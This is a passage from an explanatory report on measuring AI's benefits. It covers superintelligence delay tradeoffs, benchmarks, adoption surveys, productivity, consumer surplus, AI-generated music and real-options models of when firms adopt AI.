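Another remedy is to make missed benefits easier to see. Some US courts use software to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime. If a better program replaces the old one, the public hears about prisoners whom the new program wrongly helped to free, but not about those whom the old one would have freed and the new one kept in prison. Lehner and Yeo suggest running both programs side by side, so that people can see the old one's mistakes too. A hospital could similarly record what its AI would have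 advised before deciding whether to use it.

### Why the method weakens for superintelligence

Researchers can estimate the benefit of Waymo's cars by comparing them with human drivers on the same streets, and the benefit of a drug by comparing patients who get it with patients who don't. A superintelligence that transformed medicine and the economy would affect everyone, so there would be no unaffected group to compare against. Even a country that banned it wouldn't make a good comparison, because cures, competition and catastrophes cross borders. Extrapolating from present systems is also risky. Waymo's results on surface streets can't safely be extended to freeways, and the step from AlphaFold to superintelligence is far greater.

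The benefits have no agreed upper limit. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence could save between 1 and 90 percent of those who would die during a one-year delay, that each would gain between 10 and 1,400 years of life, and that the chance that the delay caused the loss is between 10 and 90 percent. Multiplying these figures gives between 620,000 and 70 billion years of life lost. The top of the range is over 100,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is of little use on its own.

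The benefits also interact, so we can't estimate them one at a time and add them up. Suppose old people have a 5 percent chance of dying each year: 2 percent from cancer, 2 percent from heart disease and 1 percent from everything else. If that rate stays constant, they live another 20 years on average. Curing either disease alone would raise this to about 33 years, a gain of 13. Curing both would raise it to 100 years, a gain of 80, because people saved from one disease would no longer die of the other.

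The size of the benefit also affects the size of the harm. Suppose hurrying adds one percentage point to the chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people alive. If each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the expected loss is 3.2 billion years of life, far less than the 70 billion at the top of the range. But if superintelligence could give people 1,400 more years, those it killed would lose those years too. The expected loss would then be about 112 billion years, more than hurrying could gain.

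The size of the benefit matters less than it seems when choosing between launching now and launching a year later, because either launch could bring the same benefit. As in Bostrom's model, the choice then depends mostly on the death rate and on how much risk another year of work would remove. We know the death rate quite well, but nobody can measure the reduction in risk the way Waymo measures crashes, because no one would survive a failed launch to collect the data.

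## What current indicators of benefit show

More than a billion people already use AI, so we can ask how much good it does them and how much more it could do, even though nobody can measure the benefits of a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Researchers have far more figures on how capable AI systems are and how many people use them than on whether anyone is better off as a result.

### From capability to welfare

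Suppose 100,000 people a year have a cancer that screening software could catch early. Hospitals that own the software treat 60,000 of them, and radiologists switch it on for 30,000. It brings treatment forward for only 6,000, because radiologists would have caught many of the other cancers without it and some hospitals have no earlier appointments to offer. Earlier treatment extends the lives of 3,000 of those people.

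AI's benefits generally reach people through a chain that runs from capability to welfare. *Capability* is what a system can do in a test, *availability* is whether the people who need it can get it, and *use* is whether they apply it. A *changed outcome* is a difference that wouldn't have happened without the system, such as an earlier diagnosis. *Welfare* is how well people's lives go.

Capturing more of AI's benefits means increasing welfare, and better technology is only one way to do that. If a new version of the software caught 10 percent more cancers, and the number of people who live longer as a result rose in proportion, another 300 people would live longer. If radiologists instead used the existing version for all 60,000 patients whose hospitals own it, with the same results per patient, another 3,000 people would live longer.

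| Stage | Usual evidence | How well researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores | Often and precisely |
| Availability | Prices, languages, which hospitals have a licence | In scattered cases |
| Use | Surveys of firms and workers | Often, but with conflicting answers |
| Changed outcomes | Trials, company profits, productivity | Well in trials, poorly for whole economies |
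| Welfare | Years of healthy life, what users would accept to give up AI | Rarely |

### Benchmark scores

In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, and evidence that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. But they warn that measured capabilities are hard to translate into productivity.

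One reason is that a benchmark usually supplies everything the system needs. Claude Code did well at reproducing published findings when Alizadeh and colleagues gave it the data and code, but that ability is of little use in a field where researchers don't share their code.

Usefulness also doesn't rise in proportion to benchmark scores. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the job 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time. A four-point gain on a benchmark could therefore make an unreliable assistant useful, while a much larger gain from a lower starting score might make no practical difference.

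### Adoption surveys

In the latest results from the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 25.0 percent said they used AI and 28.2 percent expected to within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The share using AI has risen quickly. It was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

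Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services." It now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts can answer yes.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on what researchers count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, in which about 41 percent reported using generative AI for work. All three figures can be right, since an employee may use a chatbot without the employer knowing, and a firm may count as a user even when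 most of its staff never use AI.

Measured adoption also depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. The polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent used it a few times a week or more, and 16 percent used it daily.

Adoption surveys can't show whether using AI did any good. Someone who uses AI to write reports nobody reads counts the same as someone who uses it to find a dangerous fault in a bridge. Firms seem better at predicting their use of AI than its results. According to the trade publication TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that just over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. But the paper also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what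 later happened in their industries.

### Company profits

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey report from the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 37 percent of 1,719 respondents said AI had added to their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6 percent both called the effect significant and credited AI with at least 5 percent of profit. Yet among organisations that use AI, the share scaling it up across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent, and 80 percent of respondents who use AI in their own jobs said it made them more productive.

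These answers are compatible, because a lawyer who drafts a contract an hour faster may spend that hour checking for invented citations or waiting for a client. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds the gains concentrated in individual tasks rather than in how whole workplaces operate. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said AI had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. People may also misjudge how much time they save.

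Profit is a poor measure of benefit even when companies report it accurately. If AI cuts every bakery's costs by 20 cents a loaf and competition forces prices down by the same amount, profits stay the same and customers get the whole benefit. A company can also raise profits by replacing helpful staff with a chatbot that wastes customers' time. McKinsey's flat figure is therefore good evidence that many firms haven't yet made money from AI, but weak evidence about how much good AI is doing.

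### Productivity and GDP

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, covers the whole economy, including gains that firms pass on to customers through lower prices. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the increase to 2.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent from the previous quarter, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters vary a lot. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

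Carollo and colleagues think that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

An effect seems easier to find in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy. But the sector's productivity had already grown by an average of 7.68 percent a year since 2010, so only about six percentage points of the increase are above that average. If the sector produces 5 percent of national output, those six points add about 0.3 points to national growth.

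Even the extra six points may not come from workers using AI. A data centre sells a lot of computing power and employs few people, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker however customers use the computing power.

GDP has a similar problem, because it includes a new data centre when a company builds it, before the centre has helped anybody and even if it never finds customers. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes part of this to spending on AI infrastructure. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent. Investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, partly because data centres displaced home building, and the homes that weren't built are part of the opportunity cost of AI.

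Real benefits can also take time to appear in productivity figures. When firms adopt a technology as general as electricity or computing, they first spend time training staff and reorganising work, which adds to costs but not yet to output. Measured productivity may therefore stall or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the *J-curve*. This pattern is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of today's figures, but it could also be used to excuse any disappointing result unless people who cite it say in advance when the gains should appear.

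### What users would accept to give up AI

If a free chatbot saves someone an evening of work, the benefit may not appear in GDP, because nobody paid for it. Economists can try to measure it as *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how many users would keep AI at any given price, and from that calculated the average sum users would need to give it up for the month.

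In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, this gives a surplus of about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher values per user, $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the interaction of the two.

The median user would have given up AI for only about $11 a month, so a minority of users account for most of the total. About 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers counted each of them at exactly $500, which contributes $60 to the average of $124.50. If these users would have needed $1,000, the average would rise to about $184 and the yearly total to $255 billion. If some of them refused only because the money was imaginary, the total would be too high. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that typical users value AI modestly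 than it is for the headline figure.

An individual's answer may also be a poor guide to what society gains. A freelance translator might refuse $500 to give up AI for a month because rivals would still have it and could work faster. If everyone lost access, the translator might be no worse off. People addicted to a chatbot may demand a lot of money to give it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, changes in the pace of scientific discovery and the profits of AI companies.

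### Health and science

Longer and healthier lives should be among the best indicators because they are close to the end of the chain, but national death rates change for many reasons, and the figures doctors use for a single disease can mislead. Suppose a patient learns at 67 that she has cancer and dies at 70. If AI had found the cancer at 64 but treatment made no difference, she would still have died at 70, but she would have counted as surviving more than five years after diagnosis. A hospital could therefore report a large improvement in five-year survival without lengthening anyone's life.

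Trials compare similar patients with and without an AI tool, and their results sometimes show that a capable tool changes very little. In LungIMPACT, an NHS trial, using AI to prioritise chest X-rays did not lead to significantly earlier lung cancer diagnosis. Comparisons outside medicine, such as those of injury rates for driverless cars, can also be informative, but each covers only one use of AI.

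In science, most figures describe output or use. AlphaFold's 3 million users are evidence that researchers find it helpful, but not of how many treatments it has helped arrive sooner. A solved problem is a clearer outcome. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The size of the benefit still depends on when mathematicians would have solved it without AI and on how people use the answer.

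### More music, little listening

Music streaming illustrates how far output can exceed benefit. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over half of all uploads on peak days. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that Deezer's software had detected more than 42 million such tracks by October 2026.

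The number of new songs overstates AI's contribution to music. By that measure, AI has roughly doubled the supply, but AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Deezer (2026) identified up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent and excluded them when calculating royalties. If AI tracks get 2 percent of streams and 85 percent of those are fraudulent, genuine streams of AI tracks make up only 0.3 percent of all streams.

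The comparison understates listeners' interest in AI tracks for two reasons. People mostly play songs that already existed, so any batch of new uploads would get a small share of streams. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which makes them harder to find. Separately, some of the benefit may go to people who enjoy making a song that nobody else hears. Still, none of this justifies counting a track that only a machine has played as a benefit.

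The fraud is also an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Streams were once a reasonable sign that somebody enjoyed a song, but because streaming services pay for them, people have a reason to produce streams without listeners. Similarly, if a health service paid hospitals for every scan that AI reads, the hospitals would have a reason to run the software on patients it can't help.

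### The missing denominator

Even if we could measure all the good AI does, we could not say what share of its potential we had captured, because nobody knows how large that potential is.

Economists disagree greatly about the size of AI's potential benefit. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the views of Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that it was hard to see very large economic gains coming from AI, given the tasks that models of the time were meant to do. Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind the consumer surplus study, expects that AI could bring massive gains in productivity. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so Acemoglu's estimate may be out of date, which shows how quickly the potential benefit can change. If the potential consumer surplus in the United States is $300 billion a year, Americans had already captured 57 percent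 of it in March, but if it is $10 trillion, they had captured less than 2 percent.

The potential benefits of AI grow as it improves, so people can gain more from it each year while getting a smaller share of what it could do for them. The table uses invented numbers.

| Year | Possible benefit | Realised benefit | Share captured | Benefit missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $200 billion | 20 percent | $800 billion |
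| 2 | $2 trillion | $300 billion | 15 percent | $1.7 trillion |
| 3 | $5 trillion | $500 billion | 10 percent | $4.5 trillion |

The realised benefit has more than doubled in two years, while the missed benefit has grown more than fivefold.

The share of possible benefit captured would also make a bad target, because governments could raise it by holding back the technology. Suppose a pause keeps the possible benefit at $5 trillion in year 4, and people capture $750 billion of it, or 15 percent. Without the pause, the possible benefit would have been $10 trillion and people would have captured $900 billion, or 9 percent. The pause raises the share but costs people $150 billion that year. It might still be a good policy because of the risks it avoids, but the higher share wouldn't be a reason for it.

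Part of the difficulty is deciding what "possible" means. In theory, every hospital could start using the best software tomorrow, with perfect records and fully trained staff, but no government could make that happen, so not all of the shortfall is a foregone benefit. Researchers can estimate what the alternative to a single decision would have achieved, such as a decision about whether to fund training in 50 hospitals, but AI as a whole involves too many possible decisions to do this for, and they affect one another.

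### Why low adoption can be sensible

An organisation that could use AI and doesn't may be missing a benefit, or it may be waiting for something better. Suppose a clinic can buy a system for $100,000 that saves it $50,000 a year for three years, a net gain of $50,000. If it waits a year, it can buy a better version for the same price and use it for two years. If that version saves $60,000 a year, the net gain from waiting is only $20,000, so the clinic should buy now. If faster progress in AI raises the saving to $80,000 a year, the net gain from waiting is $60,000, so the clinic should wait.

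This changes if the clinic can upgrade cheaply. With a free upgrade after a year, buying now gains $110,000 and is clearly best.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) develops this idea with a *real-options* model, which treats the freedom to invest later as valuable in itself. A firm can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money at once, but the installed system may gain only part of the benefit of later improvements in AI. A firm that waits can see how good AI becomes before deciding whether to pay for it. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing immediately, but the firm learns from it how to use AI well later.

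Let *k* be the firm's present skill at using AI, *d* the skill it would gain by deploying now, and *ρ* the share of later improvement that its installed system could capture. Let *P* be the chance that deploying next period would be profitable for a firm that waited. Faster expected progress then favours waiting over deploying if

*kP* > *ρ*(*k* + *d*).

In Tewari's illustration, *k* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.2. If the system can capture only 20 percent of later improvement, faster progress favours waiting whenever *P* is above 25 percent. At 80 percent, *P* would have to be above 100 percent, so faster progress never favours waiting. The table gives the value of each choice in Tewari's units, in which full deployment costs 2 and AI's present capability is 1.

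| Expected capability next period | Later improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20 percent | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80 percent | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20 percent | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90 percent | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the system is hard to upgrade, raising AI's expected capability from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying now, 0.146 to the value of waiting and 0.609 to the value of a pilot. A pilot is the best option at both levels. Greater uncertainty about AI's progress also makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can decline to buy if AI improves less than expected.

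The numbers are illustrative, and the basic model leaves out competitors, who might take the firm's customers while it waits. The model also covers only two periods. If AI keeps improving quickly, the firm may face the same choice every year and never deploy.

More importantly, Tewari's model counts only the firm's gains. A hospital may save money by waiting two years for better software while patients die of cancers that the present software would have found. The delay would be sensible for the hospital but would still be underuse. Even so, the model undermines the assumption that every firm without AI is making a mistake. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI doesn't show whether a firm without it is sensibly waiting or has never considered it, or whether a deployment was useful or came too early.

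### Who gets the benefits

Totals and averages also don't show who gains. An AI that gives one person $1 million and 999 people nothing has the same average benefit as one that gives each of them $1,000. The gap between the average of $124.50 and the median of about $11 suggests that the benefits of chatbots are quite concentrated, even among users. The median value was nearly $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

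Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, describes AI's benefits as unevenly distributed, with investment concentrated in a few countries and companies. Workers may also get less of the gain than owners. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 52.7 percent of US business output outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947. A productivity figure alone would not show the fall in workers' share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't attribute the decline to AI, however, and workers can still earn more in total from a smaller share if output grows enough.

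Measuring benefit in dollars also makes it hard to compare benefits to rich and poor people. A farmer who earns $40 a week might accept $20 to give up an AI adviser, while a banker might want at least $200 to give up a chatbot that plans holidays. The banker's chatbot would count as ten times as valuable, even if the farmer's adviser prevented a failed harvest. A measure of welfare would have to give each of the farmer's dollars more weight, and people disagree about how much.

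### Tracking benefits directly

Most regular reports on AI in the economy track investment, adoption or jobs, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the benefit to consumers by repeating its consumer surplus survey. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. Between March and July, the value per user fell slightly, and the total rose only because more people used AI.

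The average may have fallen because new users value AI less than the enthusiasts who started earlier, which could happen even if each user's own benefit rose. The tracker would be more informative if it also followed the same people over time.

The tracker is part of a project called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. It improves on counting users, but it measures only what people think they gain from tools they already have. It would largely miss the benefit of a drug that AI helped design, because patients asked about chatbots wouldn't think of the drug. It also can't measure what people would gain from tools they have never had.

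A more complete set of indicators would probably have to follow particular uses of AI from the number of people who could benefit to the results for those people. For AI that reads breast scans, a health service already knows how many women are eligible, which gives it a denominator. It could record how many of them have their scans read with the software and how many cancers doctors find earlier than in a comparison group. It could then follow how many women live longer, count the false alarms and missed cancers, and publish the results by income and region.

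The service would also need to ask hospitals that don't use the software why they don't. In an ordinary survey, hospitals would all answer no whether they can't afford the software, are running a pilot, are waiting for a better version or have evidence against it. A hospital that can't afford it may need money, but one with evidence against it may be right not to use it. Recording how long hospitals take to adopt a tool after a good trial would help separate delay from reasonable caution.

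Governments could limit gaming by basing payments on outcomes measured by someone other than the hospital, and by attaching no money to some indicators. Outcomes take longer to collect than adoption figures, so a government that wanted early results would still have to rely partly on weaker evidence.

Even good records of existing tools leave out those that nobody has built. Lists of worthwhile but missing technologies, such as Trefethen's list of vaccines and treatments, could partly fill this gap. Someone could report each year on the progress of each item, what was delaying it and how many people had died of the disease in the meantime. The list would be incomplete and might include the wrong items, but the deaths would give a rough upper limit on the lives that an earlier vaccine could have saved.
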